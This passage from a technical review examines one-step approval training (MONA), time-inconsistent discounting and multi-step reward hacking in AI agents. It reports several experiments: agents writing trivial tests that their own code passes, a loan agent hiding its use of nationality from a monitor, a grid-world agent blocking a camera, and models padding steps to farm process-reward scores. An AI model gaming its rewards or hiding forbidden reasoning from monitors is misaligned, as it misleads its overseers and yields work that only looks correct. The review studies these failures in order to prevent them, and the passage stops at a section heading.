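Language models increasingly act as approvers, and researchers have given them the same kinds of choices. Mazeika and colleagues (*Utility Engineering*, 2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the sum the model valued as much as $1,000 now. If that sum is $2,000, for example, the delay has a weight of ½. GPT-4o's weights followed a hyperbolic curve closely and a geometric one poorly, and the hyperbolic fit improved as models got larger.

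Mazeika and colleagues left models with inconsistent answers out of the main analysis, and there may be many such models. A model that discounts future money should choose the later payment more often as the extra money increases and less often as the delay increases. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most models in its tests, including several that reason before answering, did not show this pattern.

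Models whose choices fit a discount function tend to be patient. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used a standard 27-choice questionnaire and found discount rates (κ) below 0.005 per day, compared with about 0.013 for people. At those rates, under hyperbolic discounting, a payment 30 days away keeps at least 87% of its value for a model and about 72% for a person. Step-by-step reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model more present-biased and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

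*Artificial Finance* (2025) compares estimates of β and δ for seven models with those for people in 53 countries. The models clustered at the patient end, and four had a δ above 1, meaning they valued a reward more the longer they had to wait. The median β for Gemini was 1.13. With δ = 1, someone with that β would turn down $110 today for $100 tomorrow, but would choose the $110 if they made the same choice a month in advance. So a model can be time-inconsistent by giving the present too little weight.

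Instructions can also change the answers. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models choices such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. They told the models to be future-oriented in some trials and present-oriented in others. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, responded strongly to these instructions, and also became less patient when the prompt described a national disaster. Some of the other models gave the same answer every time, some gave varying answers to the same question, and GPT-4o tended to discount delayed rewards more when told to think about the future.

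### From payments to scores

These experiments provide only limited evidence of how the same evaluators would score an agent's steps. Most of them involve payments weeks or years away, while a whole software project may take an agent an hour. They also usually have the evaluator choose for itself, whereas an approver scores work for someone else and receives nothing at either date. *EconEvals* (2025) comes closer by asking models to choose on behalf of a user between $100 now and another sum after a delay of one month to five years. With a one-year delay, Claude 4.5 Sonnet switched to waiting at a smaller delayed sum than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, and switched more consistently.

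Rios-Sialer and colleagues ran an experiment that may be more relevant, testing whether models respect a deadline. They offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. Some prompts gave a deadline of one to five years, so that only the smaller sum could arrive in time. An approver instructed to look ahead as far as the release faces a similar task. The best commercial models chose correctly in 95–100% of cases, although the smaller Claude models relied on a crude rule that failed at longer horizons. About half the time, the small Qwen model they studied in detail chose the payment that would arrive too late.

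In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested how 12 models chose between investments with different risks. The models ranked the investments consistently, but the strength of their preferences shifted when the researchers reordered the options or added one that was plainly worse. These shifts changed a model's choice only when two options were close. An agent under one-step training often has to choose between actions with similar scores, so such shifts could change what it learns.

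*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared language models' answers on 15 standard tests of preferences with their behaviour in three games about sharing resources. The tests did not consistently predict the behaviour, but a model of the choices in one game helped to predict choices in the others. The preferences concerned money, fairness and the environment, so this is only indirect evidence about discounting. Still, it suggests that watching evaluators score steps would be more informative than giving them a questionnaire.

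A discount curve may be better evidence of time inconsistency in a language model than in a person. A person's preferences may change between sessions, as those of some of Halevy's students did, but a fixed model with a fixed prompt discounts a given delay by the same amount at every step. If its discount curve is not geometric, it must be time-inconsistent. In practice, the prompt grows as the agent works, which could shift the discount weights in either direction.

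Experimenters could test this directly by asking an evaluator, while it is scoring the tests, to rank two ways of writing the documentation, then asking again when the documentation is due, without giving it any new information. A changed ranking would be a preference reversal in the approver. None of these studies included such a test, but it would be easier to run on a language model than on a person, because experimenters can control exactly what the model has seen.

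## How an earlier step can exploit later ones

An approver whose standards never change can still give a high score to a step that harms the rest of the project. The agent may gain approval now by making later steps worse (*cost-shifting*), or it may use an early step to get later steps approval they don't deserve (a form of *multi-step reward hacking*). Training on the total score discourages cost-shifting but can reward multi-step hacking. One-step training removes the reward for multi-step hacking, but it prevents cost-shifting only if the approver foresees the harm to later steps.

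### A shortcut at the first step

Suppose the agent can copy the postal rates into every test instead of keeping them in one file. The reviewer finds the copied version easier to read and scores it 0.9, compared with 0.7 for the single-file version. But every later step has to work around the copies.

| | Tests | Code | Documentation | Release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
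| Careful version | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.1 |

One-step training compares only the first-step scores, 0.9 for the shortcut and 0.7 for the careful version, so the agent takes the shortcut. It gains 0.2 at that step but loses 0.9 over the next three, so training on the total would favour the careful version.

The reviewer can prevent this by subtracting the loss he foresees. If he foresees all of it, the shortcut scores 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, but any deduction above 0.2 is enough. A reviewer who looks only one step ahead deducts 0.3, so the shortcut scores 0.6 and the agent chooses the careful version.

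The timing of the loss matters more than its size. If the copied rates caused no trouble until the release and then cut its score from 0.8 to 0.1, a reviewer would have to look three steps ahead to see any loss. It also matters how likely he thinks the loss is. If he sees a one-in-five chance of losing 0.9, he deducts 0.18, and the shortcut still comes out ahead by 0.02. Approving it is the right decision if his odds are right, but a serious mistake if the loss is certain.

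The losses from small shortcuts can also add up. Suppose every step has a shortcut that adds 0.2 to its own score and takes 0.3 off each later score. The agent takes all four, and the scores are 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, for a total of 2.1. The best plan takes a shortcut only at the release, which has no later steps, and scores 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 1.0, for a total of 3.3. Only the first self scores higher when every self takes its shortcut than it would under the best plan. The last self scores 0.1 even with its own shortcut, because the three earlier ones take 0.9 off its score.

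### What coding agents leave behind

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, tested whether coding agents' earlier changes make their later tasks harder. They took 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks from the histories of 50 Python projects. Each agent did the second and third tasks twice, once starting from the project developers' code for the earlier tasks and once from its own. The tasks and tests were the same both times, so any difference came from the inherited code.

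Across five coding systems and two language models, agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own earlier work than when they started from the developers' code. The gap grew to 14.0 points when success also required the tests from earlier tasks to pass. In one sequence, an agent made a mistake in the first task and reused the faulty logic in the second, a task it had solved when it started from the developers' code.

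Most of the loss in performance came from faults already in the inherited code. Two-thirds of the agents' own starting points failed tests from earlier tasks. When the inherited code passed all of those tests and had not already solved the next task, agents did about as well with their own code as with the developers' (2.7 points better, 95% confidence interval -0.5 to 6.1). This is encouraging for step-by-step approval because an approver could run the tests, which the agents couldn't see, after each step and deduct for any failure without predicting anything.

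Poor design is harder to detect this way. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had 15 agents write 36 programs in stages, without telling them what later stages would require. One program searches source code. It starts with Python files, and later stages add five more languages and a new kind of search. An agent that builds Python's rules into every part of the program can pass the first stage but has to rewrite much of the code later.

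In 77% of runs, the programs' complexity became more concentrated in functions that were already complicated. On average, the last stage cost 2.2 times as much as the first. Asking the agents for better code improved the early versions but didn't slow the deterioration.

Some of that rising cost must come from the programs getting larger. Orlanski and colleagues did not run the later stages from better-designed code, so they could not separate the effect of program size from that of poor design. Pan and colleagues did separate them, but they followed only three tasks at a time, and the developers typically needed to change about 17 lines for each, which may be too little for a bad design to do much harm. Neither group compared training methods, so their results show that agents leave extra work for later steps, but not whether one-step training would make them leave more.

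### When the later scores rise

In the earlier postage program example, the early step of writing thin tests raises a later score instead of lowering it. When training uses the scores of the reviewer who thought ahead to the release, it affects the two kinds of exploitation in opposite ways.

| Early action | Effect on its own score | Effect on later scores | Choice when training counts the total | Choice under one-step training |
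|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the rates | +0.2 | −0.9 | Careful version | Copied rates |
| Writing thin tests | −0.3 | +0.4 | Thin tests | Thorough tests |

Farquhar and colleagues define multi-step reward hacking as an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward and needs at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. For example, an agent gains nothing extra from writing thin tests until it writes code that passes them. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action gets a high score by itself, as when a chatbot flatters a user who then rates its answer highly.

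Multi-step hacks are often harder to detect because each action may look reasonable on its own, and an early action can weaken the checks on a later one. For example, an agent might write thin tests that miss faults in the code it writes later. Over many steps, the agent can also reach situations that no human evaluator has seen, where the scores are least reliable.

### Which scores an action can influence

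Farquhar and colleagues explain the effect of one-step training with a theorem about *control incentives*. An agent has a control incentive on something if it could earn a higher score by controlling that thing directly. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a test for this, which is whether it would matter to the agent if it could choose how its action affects that thing, independently of the action's other effects.

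Tom Everitt and colleagues worked out a way to find control incentives in *Agent Incentives* (2021), using *causal influence diagrams*. These diagrams have an arrow from each quantity to every other quantity it directly affects, and they mark the quantities that the agent is trying to maximise. For the postage program, let a₁ be the action of writing the tests, s₁ the state of the project afterwards, and s₂, s₃ and s₄ its states after the code, documentation and release. The main part of the diagram is

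a₁ → s₁ → s₂ → s₃ → s₄.

Each state also has an arrow to the score for its step, so s₁ leads to r₁, s₂ to r₂, and so on. The later actions have arrows too, but those arrows don't affect the argument about a₁. The diagram allows a control incentive on a quantity exactly when we can follow arrows from the action, through that quantity, to something the agent maximises.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent maximises all four scores. Arrows lead from a₁ through every later state to that state's score, so the agent may have an incentive to control any of these states or scores. Under MONA, which combines one-step training with approval that looks ahead, training reinforces a₁ only according to r₁. The only path from a₁ to r₁ is a₁ → s₁ → r₁, so when the agent writes the tests, it has an incentive to control s₁ and r₁ but not any later state or score.

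A route through the diagram shows only that an incentive is possible, and whether one exists depends on the numbers. If there is no route, there is no incentive whatever the numbers are, so the theorem's conclusion about later scores is the stronger of its two conclusions.

This conclusion depends on the diagram being right. *Agent Incentives* gives an example in which leaving out a real arrow hides a control incentive. In the postage example, if the reviewer waits for the release before scoring the tests, the diagram needs an arrow from s₄ to r₁. This creates the path a₁ → s₁ → s₂ → s₃ → s₄ → r₁, so the agent again has a reason to influence everything along it.

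The theorem also explains why one-step training lets an agent raise its score at one step by lowering later scores. An agent with no incentive to raise later scores also has no incentive to protect them, so only the approver's forecast can stop it from copying the rates.

The agent also still has an incentive to influence r₁ itself, including by misleading the approver about how an action will turn out.

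A multi-step hack can also happen by accident. With the reviewer who looked only at the test file, one-step training produced thin tests. The coding step would benefit from them, although the agent had no reason to plan this. Farquhar and colleagues say they cannot prove that MONA rules out any particular class of hacks, because such accidents can happen. They consider accidents much less dangerous than training that searches for hacks, because long strategies that look good but are harmful should be hard to find by chance.

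### Two tasks for language models

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the main comparisons, both methods used the same scores and differed only in whether a later score could reinforce an earlier action.

In the first setting, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a small programming problem and then wrote code to solve it. Another copy of the model scored each test on whether it was valid and correct, but not on whether the tests covered the whole problem. The code's score was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, with a small penalty for long code. The researchers then ran the code on separate, better tests that were not used in training. Because the model was already good at such problems, they told it to act as a bad programmer to leave it room to improve.

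The agent trained the ordinary way earned higher scores during training than the MONA agent, but separate tests showed that it wrote worse programs. After about 500 training steps, it often wrote the same trivial test ten times. When one problem asked for a function to sort a list, the MONA agent wrote one that did, but the ordinary agent wrote a function that returned its input unchanged and ten tests that all used an already sorted list.

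Signs of this appeared before it showed in the scores. After a few hundred steps, on a problem about capitalising the first and last letters of each word, the ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences. Both agents tried the hack during training, but only the ordinary one learned it. The pattern held on average over ten runs of each method.

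The second setting involved loan decisions. The agent first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after seeing only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers generated the applications so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while whether the applicant earned more than they spent predicted it only 70% of the time. The agent received a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so if it ignored nationality it could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

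Both agents almost completely avoided the monitor's penalties. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, but the ordinary agent scored well above that, which it could do only by using nationality. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary agent's score dropped sharply, while the MONA agent's barely changed.

The monitor mattered less than expected. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed its score, so that it rewarded references to nationality, but the ordinary agent still used nationality without openly mentioning it. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began, and that this reluctance led it to a hidden method. If so, removing the monitor's penalty would not have prevented the hack.

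They also tested whether the ordinary agent's two steps were working together. They gave its rewritten applications to a copy of the original model, which had no training in making these decisions. Early in training, the copy earned nearly as much as the agent, so the hack required little coordination between the steps. Later, the agent did increasingly better than the copy because its second step had learned to use what its first step prepared.

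### A camera and two boxes

The third setting, called Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for every move. The designers want it to push in one box, and the camera ends the episode when it detects this. But if the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can put both boxes in the hole. The reward for the second box equals the penalty for 100 moves, and an episode lasts at most 50, so blocking the camera always gives a higher total reward if the agent has time to push in both boxes.

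The approval for each action came from an optimal policy under a corrected reward, which subtracted 1 for every box after the first. With this approval, one-step agents learned to push in a single box, while agents trained on the whole episode learned to block the camera. This happened both when the researchers calculated the best policy exactly and when they trained a neural network by trial and error. One-step agents without any approval couldn't learn the task, because they had no reason to move a box towards the hole.

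A training method might avoid a hack only because the agent never tries it. To rule this out, the researchers started training with an agent that always blocked the camera. MONA trained it to stop blocking the camera and to push in one box, in about as many steps as an untrained agent needed. This supports the argument from incentives, since the agent had plenty of experience of the hack leading to reward.

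The experiment provides less evidence about how good real approvers would be. The corrected reward already specified that the second box was a mistake, so its approval was better informed than a person's would be in an unfamiliar task. In the programming and loan tasks, a language model with narrow instructions scored the first step, which is a more realistic test.

### Approval that depends on results

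An approver might try to improve his forecast by finding out what happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of this in the loan task. After the agent rewrote an application, a frozen model (one that training no longer changed) made the decision, and the result of that decision became the approval for the rewriting.

A separate, frozen model took the second step, so the agent could not cooperate with its own later self. But the agent learned to rewrite applications in a way that led the frozen model to use the applicants' nationalities, even though it wasn't told them. Changing the nationalities changed the results, which showed that the hack had returned even with one-step training.

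MONA's guarantee of doing at least as well as a reference policy still applies, with the frozen model as the reference, but it doesn't prevent the use of nationality, because using nationality raises the score. In the causal diagram, the agent's action affects the approval through the frozen model's decision.

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety.

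| How the approver arrives at the score | Main limitation |
|---|---|
| 1. He predicts how he would finish the task himself and asks whether the action would help | He can't approve a plan he couldn't carry out |
| 2. He predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what it does | He can't approve a plan whose value he doesn't recognise |
| 3. He asks a better predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market | The predictor may rely on a hack that he doesn't notice |
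| 4. He finishes the task himself, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the reward he gets | The agent may steer him into completing a hack unknowingly |
| 5. He lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | The incentives are close to those of ordinary training, except for hacks that the simulator can't reproduce |
| 6. He lets the agent finish the task in reality and uses the final reward | The method becomes ordinary training |

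Farquhar and colleagues say their main language-model experiments use the second way. The frozen model in the loan task resembles the fourth, with a model in the approver's place.

The ranking concerns multi-step hacking, while cost-shifting favors the opposite order. A reviewer who saw the finished release would know that the copied rates had caused a loss of 0.9, even if he hadn't known this when he first read the tests. But the same information would let him reward tests that made the code look better than it was. If he let results only lower a score, the agent would gain by hiding the damage, because its action could still affect the approval through the results.

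He can more safely inspect the state the action has just produced. In the diagram, approval already depends on s₁, so he can run every earlier test on it without adding an arrow from a later state. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that this would catch many of the problems that coding agents pass on to later steps. It would miss damage with no visible effect yet, such as a design that will be hard to extend.

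### A pilot with a learned approver

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, began to test how the choice of approval affects the agent. Heath first confirmed the original contrast using data that Farquhar and colleagues had released, then trained new agents with a learned approver. The approver used two simple statistical models, one to estimate the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour and the other to estimate the probability that it belonged to the hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

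| | Blocks the camera and hacks | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (released data) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| One-step training with ideal approval (released data) | 0% | 99.9% |
| One-step training with the best learned approval (Heath's run) | 0% | 11.9% |

The learned approver prevented the hack, but the agent also rarely did the task. Heath points out that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack. The figures for learned approval come from a single run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. With more training, the agent might have learned either to do the task or to block the camera.

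The low success rate is therefore weak evidence that learned approval reduces performance so much, and the absence of hacking is weak evidence that it is safe. The approver may also have been too crude to teach the agent anything useful. Longer runs with several approvers of different quality would help separate these explanations, and Heath has published the code for such runs.

### Single-step hacks and lost performance

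MONA does not prevent hacks that need only one step. In the programming task, for example, the agent could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer without solving the problem. This works however good the tests are, and one-step training rewards it as readily as ordinary training does. The penalty for long code discouraged this hack here, but other tasks may not have such a safeguard.

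Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect and prevent than multi-step ones, and they advise designers to make each step no larger than the approver can judge accurately. If the agent wrote the tests and code together and received one score for both, thin tests would become part of a single-step hack, and one-step training would no longer remove the reward for them. But with smaller steps, more of an action's consequences fall on later steps, and the approver has to foresee them to stop the agent from pushing problems onto those steps.

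The experiments are also small. The two language-model tasks have only two steps each, and the researchers designed all three settings to make a hack easy to measure. In another setting, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this during training but settled on bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of training two agents over long episodes, so the result doesn't show that such cooperation is unlikely in general.

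One-step training is likely to reduce performance where the scores are reliable. A MONA agent will usually earn less recorded reward than a well-trained ordinary agent because it isn't trying to maximise the total. This helped in the programming task, where the recorded reward was misleading and the MONA agent wrote better code. If the agent's tests had measured the program well, an agent trained on the total would have had no comparable hack to find, and the MONA agent's lower reward would probably have meant worse programs.

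## What happens when training counts later approvals

One-step training tends to lose performance where the scores are reliable, so designers have a reason to count later scores too. Training can reinforce each action by every score up to the end of the episode, or only by the scores at the next few steps. Adding up every score can reward the agent for dragging out the work. Counting only the next few makes the agent's preferences at different steps conflict, although a good estimate of the scores after those steps can resolve the conflict.

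### Paying twice for the same future

Suppose the postage program is ready for release. At each step the agent can either finish, which is worth 1 and ends the episode, or polish the documentation in ways that no user will notice. The trainers use γ = 0.9, so each step of delay takes a tenth off the value of finishing. A reviewer who scores each action by what it can lead to gives finishing 1.0 and polishing 0.9, since an agent that polishes now can still finish one step later.

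Both scores are accurate, and under one-step training the agent finishes at once. But if training adds up the discounted scores, endless polishing is worth

0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.9² × 0.9 + … = 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9.

| What the agent does | True value | Sum of scores | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes at once | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Polishes once, then finishes | 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.1 |
| Polishes ten times, then finishes | 0.35 | 6.2 | −0.65 |
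| Polishes forever | 0 | 9 | −1 |

Every score of 0.9 refers to the same finished program, and the sum counts that program again at each step. Summed action values also misled the agent in Jia and colleagues' two-step example, but there the number of steps was fixed. Here the agent decides how long to continue, so the error grows with every delay. The agent's geometric weights also make it perfectly time-consistent, so its preference for polishing forever never changes.

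Scoring by advantage removes the problem. The agent can always get 1 by finishing, so finishing has an advantage of 0 and polishing has an advantage of −0.1. In every row of the table, the advantages sum to the true value minus 1, which follows from the performance difference lemma.

In this example, the reviewer could get the same result by subtracting 1 from every score. This would leave the gap between the two scores unchanged, and in an episode of fixed length it would make no difference. But when the agent can choose when to stop, adding a constant to every score rewards it for continuing, and subtracting a constant penalizes it for continuing.

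### Which extra rewards are harmless

Trainers often add rewards to guide an agent towards a distant goal, a practice called *reward shaping*. It can go wrong in much the same way as the polishing example. In a 1998 case, an agent learning to ride a bicycle received extra reward for progress towards its destination and learned to ride in circles.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Trainers first give every state a number Φ, called its *potential*, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. They then add to each step's reward

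γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state).

When the added rewards are discounted and summed over a whole episode, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel, as the forecasts do in the performance difference lemma. If the potential is zero once the episode is over, the sum is −Φ(first state) whatever the agent does, so the added rewards can't change which policy is best. Without discounting, an agent that rides in a circle gains nothing from them, because it loses as much on the way out as it gains on the way back.

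Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other change except rescaling the rewards may make a worse policy look best, unless the trainers know more about the environment. They traced some well-known failures of shaping to additions that did not have this form.

The reviewer's scores for polishing and finishing do not have it either, because they include the value of the next state but don't subtract the value of the present one. The true reward is 1 for finishing and 0 for polishing. Let Φ be the value of continuing optimally, which is 1 until the agent finishes and 0 afterwards. With the present value subtracted, polishing earns 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 and finishing earns 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, which are their advantages.

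*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) proves that an agent trained on exact advantages over an optimal policy has the same best policies at any discount factor. The best action in each state scores 0 and every other action scores less, so the agent can reach the highest possible total, 0, only by taking a best action every time. One-step training and training on the whole episode therefore favour the same behaviour, and designers gain nothing from a longer optimisation horizon. This holds only when the reference policy is optimal. With a weaker one, such as the careless programmer in the design example, the two kinds of training can still produce different plans.

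### Small errors in the advantages

Advantage estimates contain errors, and summing can turn a small error into a large one. Suppose the reviewer estimates the advantage of finishing at 0.05 and that of polishing at 0.02, when the true values are 0 and −0.1. One-step training still produces an agent that finishes, because 0.05 is the higher score. But with γ = 0.9, the estimates for polishing forever add up to 0.2, so an agent trained on the sum never finishes.

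Knox and colleagues studied this kind of error because they think it is common. Developers often learn a reward by asking people which of two short clips of behaviour they prefer, assuming that people favour the clip with more reward. Knox and colleagues argue that people instead judge how far each clip falls short of the best decisions. If so, the developers have learned approximate advantages, and they then train agents to maximise the sum of those advantages.

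The researchers tested how much this matters using simulated judgements in 90 small grid worlds. They compared agents that took the action with the highest learned advantage, as one-step training teaches, with agents that maximised the sum. The two performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs. An agent maximising the sum would never finish if it could collect a positive total by going round in a loop. If every loop had a negative total, it would always finish, even in tasks where it was better to carry on. These two rules explained which agent did better in 73 of the 75 runs.

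Subtracting the best action's score in each state made the two kinds of agent behave identically. In the example, this would leave finishing at 0 and polishing at −0.03. Knox and colleagues do not recommend the correction in practice, because it could change the best policy if people's judgements reflect total reward. They instead suggest adding clips that continue after the task has ended, with a reward of zero. This moved the best score in each state closer to zero but not all the way.

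Their account may also explain how some chatbots were trained. The developers of ChatGPT and of Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot, reinforced each reply by its own score alone, although a conversation has many turns. Knox and colleagues note that nobody had explained this choice, which amounts to setting γ to zero between replies. The choice would make sense if the people comparing replies had already considered the rest of the conversation. These chatbots would then be large-scale examples of one-step training with forward-looking approval.

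### Language models that farm step scores

A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, usually to a math problem. Developers first used these models to choose among finished solutions, and this worked well. Using them as rewards in training has been harder.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Their process reward model was trained to label a step correct if another model could reach the right answer from it in at least one of eight attempts. Its scores, like the reviewer's scores for polishing, therefore already reflected where a step could lead.

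When training added up these scores, the model learned to write many short steps that did nothing to solve the problem. In one case, it was asked to find the tenth term of a sequence and wrote steps such as "Find known numbers" and "Solve", followed by steps of a single word or an emoji. The process reward model gave the emptiest steps scores of only 0.1 to 0.2, but even these raised the solution's total, which reached 146, compared with the 5 that training assigned to a correct answer.

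| Reward during training | Test problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 24.9% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% |
| Correct answers and summed step scores | 11.2% |
| Correct answers and step scores with *Clip* | 30.3% |
| Correct answers and step scores with *Delta* | 30.7% |
| Correct answers and step scores with both | 31.4% |

The figure for summed step scores comes from the first of five passes through the training data, because the model got worse after that.

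*Clip* subtracts a threshold from every score and counts anything above zero as zero. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, a step that scores 0.95 counts as 0 and one that scores 0.2 counts as −0.7. Extra steps therefore can't raise the total. Simpler penalties were less reliable. When Gao and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount for each step, a solution padded with repetition could still score higher than a correct one.

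*Delta* subtracts the next step's score from each step's own score. When these differences are summed from any step onwards, the later scores cancel, leaving only that step's own score and the reward for the final answer. For the step scores, this is therefore one-step training. Ng and colleagues' guarantee does not cover it, because the guarantee is for potential-based shaping, which subtracts the current value from the next one.

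Both methods stopped the collapse, but adding step scores improved results by less than one percentage point over rewarding correct answers alone. Gao and colleagues found gains on most measures for other models with up to 7 billion parameters. In these results, the evidence that summing step scores does harm is much stronger than the evidence that corrected step scores help.

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar collapse with a process reward model trained on human judgements of whether each step was correct. Those judgements don't deliberately include the future, so double counting can't be the whole explanation. When the reward for each step is usually positive, the agent can raise its total reward by adding steps that earn it.

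The model had 7 billion parameters and initially averaged 39.5% on five mathematics tests. Training that summed the step scores collapsed after 25 updates, and after 80 the average had fallen to about 30%. The model had learned to describe how it would approach a problem, which scored well, and to leave out the calculations, where it might make a mistake.

They replaced the sum with a minimum. Each step up to and including the lowest-scoring one gets that lowest score as its credit, and later steps get no credit. In the polishing example, any plan that includes polishing is then worth at most 0.9, while finishing at once is worth 1. With this change, training on step scores alone raised the average to 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on correct answers alone. Training that used step scores also needed about 30% as many updates as training on correct answers alone to reach the same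 accuracy. The best result, 53.3%, came from adding a reward for correct answers on a tenth of the problems.

Reward hacking came later with the minimum, but it still happened. After 270 updates, the model trained only on step scores began to answer problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model scored each step without information about whether more would follow, so it gave these replies high scores. A single reply was enough to earn the reward, so one-step training would not have prevented this hack. Rewarding some correct answers prevented it in the main runs. In another run, with twice the weight on step scores, the answer-checking program began to accept long, repetitive solutions, and training collapsed within five updates.

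Other groups have seen similar behaviour. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites three studies in which models padded their solutions with correct but unnecessary steps, or cut them to almost nothing, without becoming more accurate. Setlur and colleagues warn that a very capable reference policy assigns high action values even to trivial steps, such as restating the question. Summing these values rewards every restatement, even though the advantage of restating is close to zero.

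### Always one step away

Training could limit how much the agent gains from farming scores by counting only the next few scores at each step. But keeping that number constant makes the agent time-inconsistent.

*Time Consistent Discounting* shows how badly this can turn out with an agent that keeps putting off its reward. The agent can collect the reward once, at any step. The reward is worth t/(t + 1) at step t, so it is worth ½ at step 1, ⅔ at step 2 and ¾ at step 3. The agent counts rewards at the present step and the next one in full, and ignores everything later.

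At step 1, the agent compares ½ now with ⅔ at the next step, so it waits. At step 2, it compares ⅔ with ¾ and waits again. Waiting looks better at every step, so the agent always plans to collect the reward next time and never does. Unlike the agent in the polishing example, which was rewarded for delaying, this agent gets nothing for it, and each self waits only because it wrongly expects the next one to collect. A geometric agent with γ = 0.9 would collect the reward at step 3, because waiting for ⅘ would be worth only 0.72 to it, less than the ¾ it could have immediately.

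A sophisticated agent does better. Each self can see one step beyond its own, so it waits if the next self will collect and collects if the next self will wait. The selves therefore alternate between collecting and waiting, which gives the agent exactly two equilibria, worth ⅔ and ½.

A deadline determines which equilibrium the agent reaches. If step 10 is the last chance, self 10 will collect, so self 9 waits. Step 10 is outside self 8's window, and self 8 knows that self 9 will wait, so self 8 collects. The same reasoning applies to earlier steps, so every even-numbered self would collect, and the agent collects at step 2 and gets ⅔. With a deadline at step 9, it collects at step 1 and gets only ½. The naive agent would wait until the deadline and get 10/11 or 9/10, so foresight makes the agent worse off here, as it did with the film voucher.

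A single network that acts at every step may not be able to alternate if it can't tell odd steps from even ones. Whatever fixed rule it follows, doing the opposite at any one step would score better. Training could then switch back and forth, as it did with the chore that each self preferred to leave to the next.

### When a longer window does worse

A longer optimisation horizon does not always bring the agent closer to the best plan. Farquhar and colleagues give a three-step example in which the agent starts by choosing one of two paths. An agent that counts only the first reward earns 91 in total, but one that counts the first two earns −91. The rewards below, chosen to fit those totals, show how this can happen.

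| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | First reward only | First two rewards | All three rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper path | 1 | −10 | 100 | 1 | −9 | 91 |
| Lower path | −1 | 10 | −100 | −1 | 9 | −91 |

The one-step agent chooses the better path by luck. The two-step agent counts the loss of 10 but not the gain of 100 that follows. Only an agent that counts all three rewards is certain to earn the most. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that even a modest claim, such as that longer horizons produce more reward, needs strong assumptions about the environments an agent will meet. They still expect this claim to be true as a rule of thumb.

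Their experiments in Camera Dropbox, the grid world where an agent can block a camera and push in two boxes, support the rule of thumb. They varied the optimisation horizon from one step to the full 50, and added noise to the approval with a standard deviation of up to 0.9, compared with a reward of 1 for pushing in a box.

With perfect approval, agents blocked the camera more often as the horizon grew. Agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well when approval was noisier, but even with a lot of noise, there was some horizon at which they performed well without hacking. Agents that received no approval also needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but they hacked less than agents with very noisy approval, so very noisy approval can be less safe than none.

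The safe range also depended on how many steps the hack took to set up. In another version of the grid world, the boxes were partly transparent, so the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before agents learned to hack. A moderately long horizon could therefore be safe if every hack took many steps. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that designers usually won't know whether this is true, so they have to choose a cautious value.

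These results are harder to interpret because Farquhar and colleagues describe two ways of counting approval. Their general formula for a longer window adds up the immediate rewards inside it and counts approval once, at the end, but the grid-world algorithm, as they describe it, adds approval to the reward at every step. If they ran it that way, a longer window also counted the same future outcomes more often, so some of the change in behaviour may have come from double counting instead of longer planning.

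### An estimate at the end of the window

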